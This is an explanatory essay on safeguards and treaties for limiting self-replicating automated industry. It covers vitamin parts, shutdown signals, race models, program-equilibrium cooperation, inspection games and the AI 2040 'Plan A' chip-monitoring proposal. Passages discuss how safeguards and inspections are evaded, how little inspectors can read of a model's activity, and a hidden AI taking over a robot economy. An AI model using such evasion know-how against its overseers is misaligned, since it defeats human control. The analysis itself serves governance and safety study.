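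An owner who wants to grow can weaken this safeguard by stockpiling parts. With *k* spare parts for every working machine, the owner can multiply the number of machines by 1 + *k* after deliveries stop. One spare per machine allows one more doubling, and a thousand allow almost ten doublings. A supplier who wants to keep control must therefore deliver parts only as the owner needs them.

The best part for limiting replication is very hard to make, easy to count and built into each copy. Chips fit well, but a mould does not because one mould can serve many copies. As with any vitamin part (one the machines cannot make themselves), the supplier loses control if the owner learns to make it or finds a second supplier, so competing suppliers would need limits too.

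### Shutdown signals and copying checks

An outside authority could be able to shut a factory down. The owner could block a stop signal, so it is safer to make the factory stop unless it regularly receives a signal to keep running. Freitas and Merkle's example is BattleBots, a televised contest between armed robots. Its rules require a robot's weapons and drive motors to lose power within one second if the radio signal is lost.

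A rival could stop such a factory by jamming the signal, so owners would want each permission to last for some time. If it lasts 30 days, a factory can keep growing for up to 30 days after the authority withdraws its approval. In 30 days, a factory that doubles once a year grows by 6%, and one that doubles every five weeks grows by 81%.

A machine can also have a built-in limit, such as a date after which it stops working. Plant breeders tried something similar with "terminator" seeds to keep modified genes from spreading, but had only limited success. A more elaborate design for tobacco uses one gene that kills seeds and another that blocks the first. The plants reproduce normally by themselves, but if they cross with ordinary tobacco, the two genes separate and the seeds can't grow. A stolen machine could fail in the same way if it needed a matching component that never left the site.

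Copying checks are meant to stop changes from passing to later copies, where selection could favour them. A small error in an ordinary plan might alter one part and leave the rest working. If the plan is encrypted in the right way, any copying error turns it into nonsense, and the copy fails. A factory can also compute a short fingerprint of the plan before and after copying, and reject the copy if the fingerprints differ. With a 128-bit fingerprint, a random error goes undetected about once in 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> cases.

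That practically eliminates accidental errors in the plan, but not changes elsewhere. If a factory calibrates each new measuring instrument against an old one, small errors can build up from copy to copy even though the plan stays perfect. Control programs that learn can change too. Freitas and Merkle quote the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that error tolerance is the root of all evolvability, and a working factory has to tolerate some errors. A fingerprint also doesn't stop an owner from deliberately changing the plan and issuing a new fingerprint.

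Several safeguards protect against accidents much better than one. If three independent safeguards each fail one time in a hundred, all three fail together one time in a million. They don't give the same protection against an owner, who can remove all three with a single order.

### The runaway-replicator debate

Much of this engineering was a response to fear of an accident. In 1986 Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised molecular manufacturing, warned that artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. People called this the "gray goo" problem. The machines would need no owner or supplier, because they could feed on plants and animals.

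Freitas (2000) calculated in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* that machines copying themselves every 100 seconds could in theory consume all life on Earth in about two hours if somebody had already spread them around the world. They would take about a month if they drifted on the wind from a single place. Waste heat sets a tighter limit. Freitas assumes that making a kilogram of machines releases about 100 megajoules, so consuming all life while warming the Earth by only about 4°C would take around 20 months. Faster machines would produce more heat and be easier to detect.

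This reassurance depends on the machines being inefficient. By Freitas's figures, machines that needed a thousandth as much energy could complete the last doubling in 14 hours instead of 19 months, with the same warming. He knew of no design that efficient. He recommended research into defences, satellite monitoring for unexplained heat, and a moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves independently.

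Defenders have one advantage because destroying a machine usually takes less time than building it. Freitas calculates that defenders can hold a population of replicators steady if there are at least as many defenders as the number of replicators multiplied by the time needed to destroy one, divided by the time one needs to copy itself. If a team could disable a factory in a week and each factory built one copy a year, one team could hold 52 factories steady. Disabling a factory would take much longer if its owners were armed.

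The Foresight Institute and its partners drew up guidelines for molecular nanotechnology in 1999 and 2000, with help from Freitas and Merkle. The guidelines bar replicators that can copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. They recommend encrypted plans, records of every replication, and built-in safeguards such as expiry dates and dependence on artificial vitamins and broadcast instructions. Anyone could use most of the products, but only groups that accepted the guidelines would get the means of making them.

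The guidelines were voluntary. The nanotechnology company Zyvex, where Freitas and Merkle worked, was an early supporter. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought they might be a bit too cautious. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of safeguards, including safeguards for self-replicating machines. The final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible.

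The guidelines propose cheaper insurance for those who follow the rules and worse access to technology and markets for those who don't. If the limits reduced an owner's growth rate from 0.8 to 0.6 a year, restricted access would have to lower a rule-breaker's growth rate by at least 0.2 a year to remove the advantage of breaking the rules. It could do so only while the rule-breaker still needed other people's chips.

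In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that fast production doesn't need free-living replicators. A free-living replicator has to find its own fuel and process whatever materials it encounters, which makes it needlessly complicated and inefficient. A desktop factory with fixed machines and conveyor belts would work better. *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003) similarly proposed a self-contained, centrally controlled factory that people could use widely without the risk of machines getting out of control.

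This is a good answer to the fear of an accident, and it applies even more clearly to steelworks and robot plants, which can't spread through a forest and consume it. It doesn't remove the danger from competition, because fixed factories that build more factories on their owner's orders can still multiply exponentially, and a rival can give the owner a reason to keep ordering more.

Freitas and Merkle oppose a ban on molecular nanotechnology research partly because of competition. They expect a ban to fail and mainly slow the responsible groups that would otherwise develop defences. The same objection applies to their own safeguards if those safeguards slow growth and only responsible owners adopt them.

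### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a race between AI developers affects the precautions they take. The model also fits other technologies in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each of *n* teams has a skill *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility between teams. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on lowering safety.

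Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and the extra risk in those cases costs it ε/*n*. At equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so

*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

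If teams know their own skill, *x*, but not their rivals', each chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. If everybody's skill is public, the best team wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. It chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, which is just low enough that the second team wouldn't gain by taking the risks needed to overtake it. With μ equal to 1, the chances of disaster are as follows:

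| Teams and hostility | No skills known | Own skill known | All skills known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More hostility between teams always makes disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. Information about skill also raises the risk, because a team takes more risks when it knows it is weak and has to catch up, or when it leads and knows a rival is close behind.

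Friendliness alone may not be enough to prevent disaster. When each of two teams knows only its own skill and μ is 1, the chance of disaster is still about a third as hostility approaches zero. A team that restored its precautions would let a weaker and less careful team win.

Skill greatly affects the risk. If μ doubles to 2, the chance of disaster for two fully hostile teams falls from 50% to zero when no team's skill is known, and from 67% to 42% when every team's skill is known. At high μ, adding teams can lower the risk if each knows only its own skill. With μ at 4 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers it from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks and the most skilled of five is rarely weak.

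### Whether owners would keep the limits

For an owner of self-replicating factories, *s* could stand for how many of the replication limits it keeps, and *c* for how fast its industry would otherwise grow. A low μ then means that removing the limits adds a lot of speed compared with ordinary differences between owners. The formula implies that two fully hostile owners who don't know their own or each other's strength keep all their limits only if μ is at least 2, and that five such owners do so only if μ is at least 5.

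Limits are therefore more likely to survive if they barely slow growth. Limits that halved an owner's growth rate from 0.8 to 0.4 a year would hold it back as much as consuming half its output. If they reduced the rate only to 0.76, an owner who removed them would be just 22% larger after five years than one who kept them. A fingerprint check on the plans takes almost no time, so an owner might keep it even under intense competition. Waiting for vitamin parts could slow growth a great deal, and the owner would be tempted to start making them.

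The comparison with factories fails in two ways. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but with factories, any owner who removes a limit might cause one, including those who are losing. If each of five owners independently has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one is 41%. But an industrial accident might hurt mainly the owner responsible, which would encourage more care than the model predicts.

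Industrial growth also has no fixed end point, so an owner who falls behind can respond later, and an owner who removed a limit can try to restore it. That may be difficult once the factories can make their own vitamin parts.

The most important difference from the model is in what the owners can see. In the model, the information that raises the risk is about skill. Owners who could see each other's replication limits might each agree to keep their own as long as the others did. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements as a way out of the race but don't model them. Inspectors would have to be careful, because confirming a rival's limits might also reveal how close the race was.

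### Programs that read each other

Owners could write such a bargain into the programs that run their factories. A promise alone doesn't make restraint stable in a single play of the prisoner's dilemma, but each owner could leave the decision to a control program that can read the other owner's program before acting.

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes the simplest program that makes cooperation stable. The program compares its own code with the other owner's program, then chooses restraint if the two are identical and expansion if they differ at all. With the payoffs used earlier, two owners who both choose this program get 4 each. If owner A switches to any other program, B's program expands and A gets at most 2. Neither owner gains by switching, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium without repeated play or outside enforcement.

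One extra space in the code is enough to break cooperation. Two owners with different mines and machines would need different programs, even if both wanted peace. Mutual expansion also remains an equilibrium, since an owner gains nothing by choosing restraint against a program that always expands.

Conitzer's co-author Caspar Oesterheld designed a sturdier program that restrains itself unconditionally 1% of the time. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates it in turn, and so on. Each level has a 1% chance of ending the chain, so it ends after about 100 levels on average. The last program restrains itself, and every program above it copies that choice. The two programs don't need identical code. Against a program that always expands, this one expands 99% of the time, so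 the aggressor averages only 2.03 instead of 4.

### Restraint by proof

A program can also predict another program by looking for mathematical proofs about it instead of simulating it. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study programs that do this to each other, searching proofs up to a set length. A cautious program expands unless it finds a proof that the other will hold back, while a trusting program holds back unless it finds a proof that the other will expand.

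The trusting program sounds more peaceful, but if the permitted proofs are long enough, two trusting programs both expand and two cautious ones both restrain. For the cautious programs, the argument goes like this:

1. If there were a short enough proof that both programs restrain, both would find it and restrain. The statement "both restrain" would then be true.
2. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb says that if you can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, then you can prove the statement itself. Critch and colleagues use a version that also limits the length of the proof.
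3. A short enough proof that both restrain therefore exists. Both programs find it and restrain.

The same argument shows that two trusting programs will both expand, so the prediction of conflict is self-fulfilling. At talks to around 100 computer science students and academics in total, about 95% wrongly guessed that two cautious programs would find no proof and would both expand.

A cautious program is safe from exploitation because it restrains itself only after proving that the other program will too. It also cooperates with many programs unlike itself, provided they restrain themselves towards any program whose restraint is easy to verify. But it expands against a program whose code is too complicated to analyse, even if that program would have restrained itself. Owners would therefore have a reason to write clear code.

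A trusting program can be easy to exploit if it has too little time to search for proofs. If it considers only proofs of up to ten characters, it can't even prove that a program that always expands will expand, so it restrains itself and gets nothing. Longer searches can be very slow because the time needed to try every possible proof grows exponentially with the permitted length. Starting with a known proof would avoid most of that work.

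In 2022, Critch and colleagues conjectured that a cautious program would exploit a trusting one, but couldn't prove it. They also left open how to design a program for a game with a third option that is more tempting and more harmful than ordinary defection. Factory owners face such a game because they can restrain themselves, expand or attack. A program for it should try for mutual restraint first, then fall back on peaceful expansion before resorting to attack.

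Critch and colleagues suggest that similar reasoning could apply to human institutions. Two companies that cooperate only because they know little about each other might turn hostile once they open their records and each can confidently predict that the other will betray it. They would do better to open their records only after both have adopted a cautious policy of cooperating once each knows that the other will.

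### Whether the displayed program is the one that runs

All these results depend on each side seeing the other's true operating procedures. A factory owner could display a peaceful program and run a different one. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a cheat gets 5 if the trick works, but only 2 if the rival discovers it in time and expands too. If the chance of discovery is *d*, cheating brings 5 − 3*d* on average, which is less than the 4 from honest restraint when *d* is above one third. If a one-sided lead were worth 20 instead of 5, the rival would have to catch at least 89% of cheats to make cheating worse than restraint.

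Checking would be difficult. A chip can sign a fingerprint of the program it is running, but the rival has to trust whoever made the chip. Even a genuine program can act on false data, for example if its owner feeds it false reports that the rival has started to expand. The program might also control only some of the owner's factories.

In the theory, each program makes one choice, but factories operate for years. An owner could install a new program the day after an inspection, so the rival would have to keep checking, and any gap between checks would add to the detection delay.

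AI control systems may also be unreadable in practice, because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training. A rival could have all of these numbers and still be unable to prove what the system would do. In that case, a cautious program would expand. Showing a rival the whole control system could also reveal how to sabotage it.

Broadcast control would make inspection easier, because inspectors could focus on one central computer instead of millions of machines. They would still need to be confident that the owner had no second transmitter.

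Owners could also give up physical options, which may be easier to verify than software. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss disarmament in which players take turns removing some of their options, and each confirms the other's step before taking the next. Each step must leave nobody better off by stopping, which isn't always possible. Suppose two owners each have ten plants that make chips, which their machines can't make themselves, and they agree to buy chips from a neutral supplier instead. If they close one plant at a time, an owner who stops early is ahead by only one plant. A rival can see that a plant has closed, although the owner might have another hidden elsewhere.

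## Agreements between states to limit production

An agreement to limit production is worth signing only if each side can count what the other has. Self-replicating production is harder to count than warships or missiles, partly because most of it has peaceful uses. States can still look for a hidden chip plant with satellites, spies and customs records, and a treaty can give their inspectors the right to enter it.

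### What outsiders can count

An agreement could limit the machines themselves, the things they need or the weapons they make.

| Limit on | What outsiders can see | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | The few plants that make them, and large data centres | Smuggled chips |
| Robots | Sales and exports | Robots that factories build for their own use |
| Energy | Power stations, power lines and waste heat | What the owner does with the energy |
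| Weapons | Missile silos, ships and large aircraft | Drones, and factories that could switch to making them |
| Land and mines | Nearly everything on the surface | Underground sites |
| Sites in space | Launches | What a factory builds after it lands |

Chips are the easiest input to count today because so few plants can make them. Limits on energy may be the hardest to evade, since every machine needs it, but they could also restrict the supply to homes and hospitals.

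Robots are hard to count. Semafor's *US robot makers push to counter China in a hold* quoted an executive in March 2026 as saying that humanoid robots didn't yet have their own import classification code. Robots built by other robots on the same site would never pass through customs. A treaty would also have to define a robot, or an owner could get around a limit by replacing five two-armed machines with one that has ten arms.

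### The Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 is the best-known treaty to limit military capacity between rival industrial powers. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new ship of either type could exceed 35,000 tons, and the five countries agreed to build almost none for ten years.

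The treaty had no inspectors. Each government told the others when it started a ship and how big it would be, and the others checked through naval attachés, newspapers and spies. They could count battleships reliably and had time to respond, because each one took about three years to build in a shipyard that people could watch. Size was harder to check, and several Italian and Japanese cruisers were heavier than their governments admitted. After the treaty expired, Japan built the battleship *Yamato* behind screens. It was nearly twice the old size limit, and American intelligence underestimated it for most of the war.

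Japan's withdrawal, not cheating, ended the treaty. It had limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies raced to build large cruisers until the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit those as well in 1930. Japan, which resented its lower ratio, gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

The treaty also did not limit shipyards or steelworks. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, had accepted the lower ratio partly because Japan would have done even worse in an unlimited race against American industry. He was right about American industry: in July 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the navy by about 70%, which Japan could not match.

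Self-replicating production can multiply the shipyards and factories that build weapons, as well as the weapons themselves. Suppose two states limit their weapons but let their factories double every year. After five years, each has 32 times as much industry and can build in one month an arsenal that would have taken 32 months. A limit on finished weapons would then restrain very little, so an agreement would have to cover the factories as well.

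### How often inspectors have to look

Inspections cost money and can expose secrets, so governments want no more of them than they need. Game theorists model this as an inspection game, in which a state chooses whether to cheat and an inspector chooses whether to inspect, neither knowing what the other will do.

The state's payoffs below come from the earlier prisoner's dilemma. If the inspector catches a violation, the rival expands too. The inspector loses 1 by looking, 10 by missing a violation, and 3 in total by catching one, since some harm has already happened.

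| State's payoff, inspector's payoff | Inspector looks | Inspector doesn't look |
|---|---|---|
| State complies | 4, −1 | 4, 0 |
| State cheats | 2, −3 | 5, −10 |

No combination in the table is stable. If the inspector always looks, the state complies, and then looking is a waste. If the inspector never looks, the state cheats. Each side therefore has to be unpredictable:

1. If the inspector looks a third of the time, cheating and complying both bring the state 4 on average. This is the same threshold as for an owner who displays a false control program.
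2. If the state cheats with probability *q*, looking costs the inspector 1 + 2*q* and not looking costs 10*q*. These are equal when *q* is one eighth.

At equilibrium the inspector looks a third of the time and the state cheats an eighth of the time. Harsher punishment doesn't change how often the state cheats, because the cheating rate *q* depends only on the inspector's payoffs. If a state caught cheating got 0 instead of 2, the inspector would need to look only a fifth of the time, but the state would still cheat an eighth of the time.

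A treaty can do better by fixing the inspection rate in advance. If inspectors have to look 34% of the time, whatever they expect to find, a rational state never cheats because it always does better by complying. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia had a fixed quota of this kind, allowing each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year.

Inspectors also miss violations. If a visit uncovers an existing violation only 60% of the time, the required inspection rate rises from 33% to 56%. If it uncovers one less than a third of the time, even constant inspection isn't enough.

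Large violations are easier to find than small ones. Suppose a state declares 1,000 factories and inspectors visit 50 at random. If the state is cheating at one site, they have a 5% chance of visiting it. If it is cheating at ten, they have a 40% chance of visiting at least one. With the payoffs in the table, the risk of being caught deters the state only from cheating at eight or more sites. Cheating at seven factories matters more than adding seven missiles to a large arsenal would, because seven factories that double in number every year become 1,000 in just over seven years.

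### The bargain in Plan A

The most detailed proposal for an agreement that would also cover factories is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. Its scenario describes, year by year, how the United States and China could delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. The group recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, but does not predict that it will happen.

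Kokotajlo explained the bargain in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded that month. The two countries would prevent AI from rapidly speeding up the research that improves it. They would publish what happens in the data centres that train AI, but keep customers' conversations private. Companies in other countries could then catch up. If the agreement broke down, each side could destroy the computing capacity the other had built since signing.

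Under the agreement, the United States would give up its lead in AI methods, since everybody could read how its companies train their models, but it would keep some of its lead in computing power. Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders have little reason to sign now because they believe their position will improve with time. They might change their minds if they came to fear losing control of AI, or concluded that they wouldn't catch up before the United States had superintelligence.

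Neither side would have to trust the other. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes the monitoring in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*:

1. Inspectors from both countries make sure that the few companies and plants that produce advanced chips supply only licensed customers.
2. The two governments find existing chips by locating large data centres and tracing the rest through sales records.
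3. They move the chips to data centres that the other side can inspect, where special equipment shows what the chips are doing.

The group estimates that this would find 98.5% of existing chips, but nobody has tested that figure by trying to trace the world's chips. Smuggling makes the estimate less certain, because China's government may not know where all its chips are, in which case it couldn't prove its honesty even if it wanted to. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop, and Kokotajlo expects it to add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of a new data centre.

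Finding the chips is also easier than understanding what runs on them. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog cited a July 2026 Anthropic paper, which estimated that inspectors can read less than a tenth of a model's activity. Kokotajlo's answer to such doubts is to let everyone read the records as they appear, because rivals and academics would be harder to fool than government auditors. If auditors came once a month, a company could do as it liked between visits, and an expert might disguise dangerous research as harmless.

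### Robot permits and 200-fold growth

In the scenario, AI reaches the level of the best human experts by the mid-2030s and pauses there, while the number of AI workers and robots keeps rising. Kokotajlo says this workforce could double once or twice a year. Governments fear this would be destabilising, so they hold growth to about one doubling a year by capping the number of robots and the amount of computing power and letting owners trade permits. Kokotajlo doesn't count this limit among the plan's core principles.

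Alexander's reason is that if the United States grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, an American economy that started out the same size as China's would be about nine times as large after ten years. The scenario also confines AI-assisted industry to special economic zones, where all the parties monitor its growth.

*Plan A by AI 2040*, a critical commentary, quotes a scenario in which production of robots and computing power may grow fourfold a year and the American cap in 2032 is 80 million robots. If that cap kept rising fourfold a year, it would reach 1.28 billion in 2034, nearly four robots for every American. The world had about 10,000 humanoid robots in 2025, although the scenario may also count other kinds.

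The limits are therefore loose by ordinary standards. In the AI Futures Project's economic model, world output still grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year, or one doubling every 16 months. Damon Binder estimates that an automated economy would double every 14 months if it worked around the clock and reinvested everything, allowing for construction time. Growth under Plan A's limits would be nearly as fast as this, which is one of the main estimates of growth without limits. The AI Futures Project expects growth without limits to be even faster, so the cap would mainly keep the two sides growing at a similar pace and prevent the most extreme speeds.

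In the scenario, owners want robots so badly that a permit costs about $200,000. The commentary predicts a higher price, which is plausible at first because Binder's round-the-clock robot earns about $5,000 a week and would earn back the price of its permit in nine months. A price of $200,000 would make more sense once robots were so common that their work had become cheap.

If the cap rose from 20 million to 80 million robots in a year, governments could sell 60 million new permits at $200,000 each. That would raise $12 trillion, about two fifths of American output in 2025. In the scenario, the money pays for a "citizen's dividend", which Alexander says rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. But a government that depends on permit revenue has a reason to press for a higher cap, and a company saves $200,000 for each robot it hides, so inspectors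 would have to watch for cheating by companies as well as by states.

The commentary expects dividing the permits to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, and sees no obvious way to balance the two countries' interests. The United States would object to permits based on the number of robots each country already had, while equal permits per person would reduce China's lead. China installed almost nine industrial robots for every American one in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, but has only about four times as many people. If both countries' robot numbers then grew at the same capped rate, the starting ratio would become permanent, as Japan feared in the 1930s.

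### Covert projects

Critics of Plan A worry most about what inspectors would miss. Alexander assumes that China hides 1.5% of its chips and uses them to train a military AI. The group calculates that this AI would take more than a decade to give China a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo's team analyzed a scenario where a secret project runs on smuggled chips under a hydroelectric power station, and found that it had too little computing power to overtake the projects in the open.

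He adds that people who fear covert projects should fear having no agreement even more, because if a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years, today's huge data centres could do it in a few months. This is a good reply to people who prefer an unrestricted race, but a weaker one to people who want stricter limits.

In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic proposed destroying the chip plants and the machines that equip them, so that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years if the agreement collapsed. Someone replying for the group said this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but warned that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter more if everyone else had stopped. The critic answered that a secret AI would be more dangerous under Plan A, because it could take over a vast robot economy that already existed. Without that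 economy, it would have to build factories that others would notice and could bomb. The risk of such a takeover is a serious weakness in Plan A, which lets output grow 200-fold.

The reassuring estimate for chips doesn't apply to factories either, because hidden factories, unlike hidden chips, can make more of themselves. Suppose inspectors find 98.5% of a country's automated industry and hold it to one doubling a year, while the hidden 1.5% doubles twice a year. The hidden part catches up in six years. Inspectors would probably find it sooner, because it would need mines and power stations. If they could detect it at 5% of the size of the declared industry, they would find it after 21 months. But they would have to search for undeclared sites as well as visit the declared ones.

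Kokotajlo's group has also run about 100 war games, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. In three or four, the countries agreed to shut down most AI and one or both secretly kept a small project going. About ten games began with the two countries leaning towards Plan A, and these went much better on average. In roughly two of the failures, the players limited computing power without making research public. They learned little about controlling AI, and then a new American government lifted the limits. The games are weaker evidence than what governments have done, because they show what informed players find plausible.

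### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

In Plan A, the last resort against a country that monitoring showed to be cheating is to destroy its new data centres. This is deterrence by sabotage, except that both sides agree to it beforehand. New chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the rival country. As a cruder alternative, the United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada, so that each could seize the other's data centres without attacking its homeland.

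Tom Davidson objected that threatening to destroy a rival's chips is a weaker deterrent than threatening nuclear retaliation. A country that carried out the threat would expect to lose its own chips, so it might tolerate the cheating instead. Chips would also have accumulated during the agreement, so a project a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be a month away in 2033. Davidson would rather limit new chips and let software improve, because if the agreement failed, building more chips would take a long time.

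Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but points out that nobody can uninvent a better algorithm. He agrees that destroying the chips would be enormously expensive and thinks it should be expensive, so that countries would do it only to stop something worse. The cost would also keep them in the agreement, and it would grow every year as their economies relied more on AI.

For production in general, the threat to return to the starting point soon stops being believable, because after 200-fold growth it would mean destroying 99.5% of output. Plan A would destroy only the chips, but if the robots depended on them, much of the economy would stop too. The threat of a smaller punishment, such as withholding next year's permits or spare parts, would be easier to believe.

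### Signing to slow a rival

A country might also sign an agreement mainly to slow its rival. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China is behind in advanced AI models and the hardware to run them, so it would benefit from slowing everyone else while it speeds up. Kokotajlo accepts that publishing American methods would be a serious concession, and says negotiators could ask for more in return. Alexander lists this motive among China's reasons to agree, since China is losing the race and would prefer a tie.

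An agreement can be useful even if a country joins it to slow a rival. Japan had this motive in 1922 and kept roughly to the limits on battleships for over a decade. But a country with this motive may leave once it has caught up. The positions are reversed in robots, where China is far ahead, so the United States would gain more from a limit. An agreement that covered both chips and robots would give each side something to lose by leaving.

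The National Institute for Public Policy also argues that counting and capping doesn't suit AI, because AI is useful for almost everything and isn't a type of weapon. The same argument applies even more to factories. The negotiators in 1922 could limit battleships because battleships had no civilian use. A limit on robots would also reduce the supply of houses and medicine, and people on both sides would press their governments to relax it.

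Governments may also struggle to carry out the agreements they sign. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* notes that private companies own the American data centres, courts protect their property, and treaties need the Senate's consent. China is good at building infrastructure and directing firms, but much less suited to independent auditing and openness. Kokotajlo has since said that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same. *AI 2040* gives Plan A, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance.

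### How much governments would have to watch

Other critics compared the plan to a "global panopticon", a prison where guards can see every inmate. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that people in the technology industry too easily assume only a world dictatorship could enforce ordinary regulation. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres, so inspectors could ignore laptops and small firms.

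This is convincing for chips at present. But Alexander also expects that dangerous AI may one day run on the sort of hardware a university owns, and that preventing this entirely could take measures that look authoritarian. Production could pose the same problem if factories shrank to the size of Carl Feynman's one-metre shed. Inspectors could then control the sheds' supply of vitamin parts instead of searching every garden.

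Inspecting the special economic zones might be more intrusive than inspecting the data centres. If all growth happened inside the zones and total output rose 200-fold, they would contain more than 99% of the economy. Foreign inspectors would then be watching nearly all production.

### Sharing the gains

States can make cooperation worth more instead of capping output. Suppose the two sides in the prisoner's dilemma set up a shared fund that pays each of them 1.5 a year, but only while both hold back. Each side then gets 5.5 from mutual restraint instead of 4, more than the 5 it would get by expanding first. This turns the game into a stag hunt, so the fund helps only if each side expects the other to hold back too.

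The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 used this approach by promising access to peaceful nuclear technology to countries that give up nuclear weapons. Plan A similarly offers countries outside the main bargain data centres on their territory, access to AI and a share of the wealth if they accept its rules. Yearly benefits protect the agreement better than a single payment, because a country that cheats can lose future benefits. Self-replicating machines would be the worst thing to give, because a country could keep expanding production with them after breaking the agreement.

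Eric Drexler argues that very large gains can by themselves make cooperation more attractive. If everyone can become far richer, taking a rival's share adds little and risks a great deal. Whether he is right depends on how people value extra wealth.

Suppose two states each have an output of 1, and each doubling is worth as much to them as the one before. They can share future output equally, or they can race for it, in which case the winner gets all of it and the loser stays at 1.

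| Total future output | Gain from sharing | Gain from winning | Chance of winning needed to prefer a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 doubling | 2 doublings | 50% |
| 32 | 4 doublings | 5 doublings | 80% |
| 1,024 | 9 doublings | 10 doublings | 90% |

Drexler's argument applies well to agreements between states. When the total is 1,024, a state should race only if it is more than 90% sure of winning, and two rivals can't both be right to be that sure. If losing meant destruction, a state would have to be even surer.

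The argument fails for leaders who want power over others rather than wealth. A state that cares only about its share of the total gets half by sharing and everything by winning, however large the total is, so it should race whenever its chance of winning is above 50%. Leaders concerned about security may reason the same way even if they aren't greedy, because a rival with more factories could use them to make weapons. Large gains therefore support an agreement best when states also have some protection against losing their share later.

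### Negotiating when one could conquer

One suggestion from 2025 is that a leader could provide such protection by negotiating when it could instead conquer its rival. This would show good faith, so the rival could trust it to keep the agreement. The idea is appealing because a state's actions are usually better evidence of its intentions than its promises are.

An offer to negotiate is stronger evidence that the leader is honest when a greedy leader would be less likely to make one. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the leader is honest, and that an honest leader would always offer to negotiate. If a greedy leader would offer only 10% of the time, an offer raises the rival's confidence that the leader is honest to 91%. If a greedy leader would offer 80% of the time, that confidence rises to only 56%.

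Greedy leaders often have reason to negotiate. Say the leader has an 80% chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of everything at stake. Fighting is worth 72% of the total to it on average, so even a purely selfish leader would accept a settlement that gave it 75%. An offer to settle is evidence of good faith only if the leader would take less than it expects to get by fighting.

Even a generous offer may be weak evidence of peaceful intent if the leader is growing faster than its rival. Suppose the leader's chance of winning a war will rise to 95% next year. War would then be worth about 86% of the total instead of 72%, so a patient aggressor would negotiate now and attack later. The offer is much better evidence when the lead is about to disappear, because the leader is giving up its last good chance to attack. Rivals have the most reason to fear a leader that is outgrowing everyone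 else.

The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a rough test of whether a leading state can reassure a rival by offering to accept international control. The United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed putting atomic energy under international control but would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wasn't reassured, and its leaders wanted the United States to disarm first. The test is imperfect because the United States had only about nine bombs and couldn't easily have conquered the Soviet Union. It is still relevant because a rival can't always tell whether a leading state is holding back or is unable to win.

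A leading state could make its good faith clearer by giving up some of its power to conquer, for example by opening its factories to inspection before its rival does or by selling the rival some of its faster machines. This would also bind later governments, which may not share the intentions of the one that signed the agreement.

### The law in December 2026

No international agreement in force in December 2026 limits how much automated industry a state or company may build, and no national law appears to target machines that build more of themselves. Factories still need planning permission, mining licences and pollution permits, and export controls restrict who can buy the best chips. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, which takes effect in January 2027, covers the safety of machines but does not limit their number.

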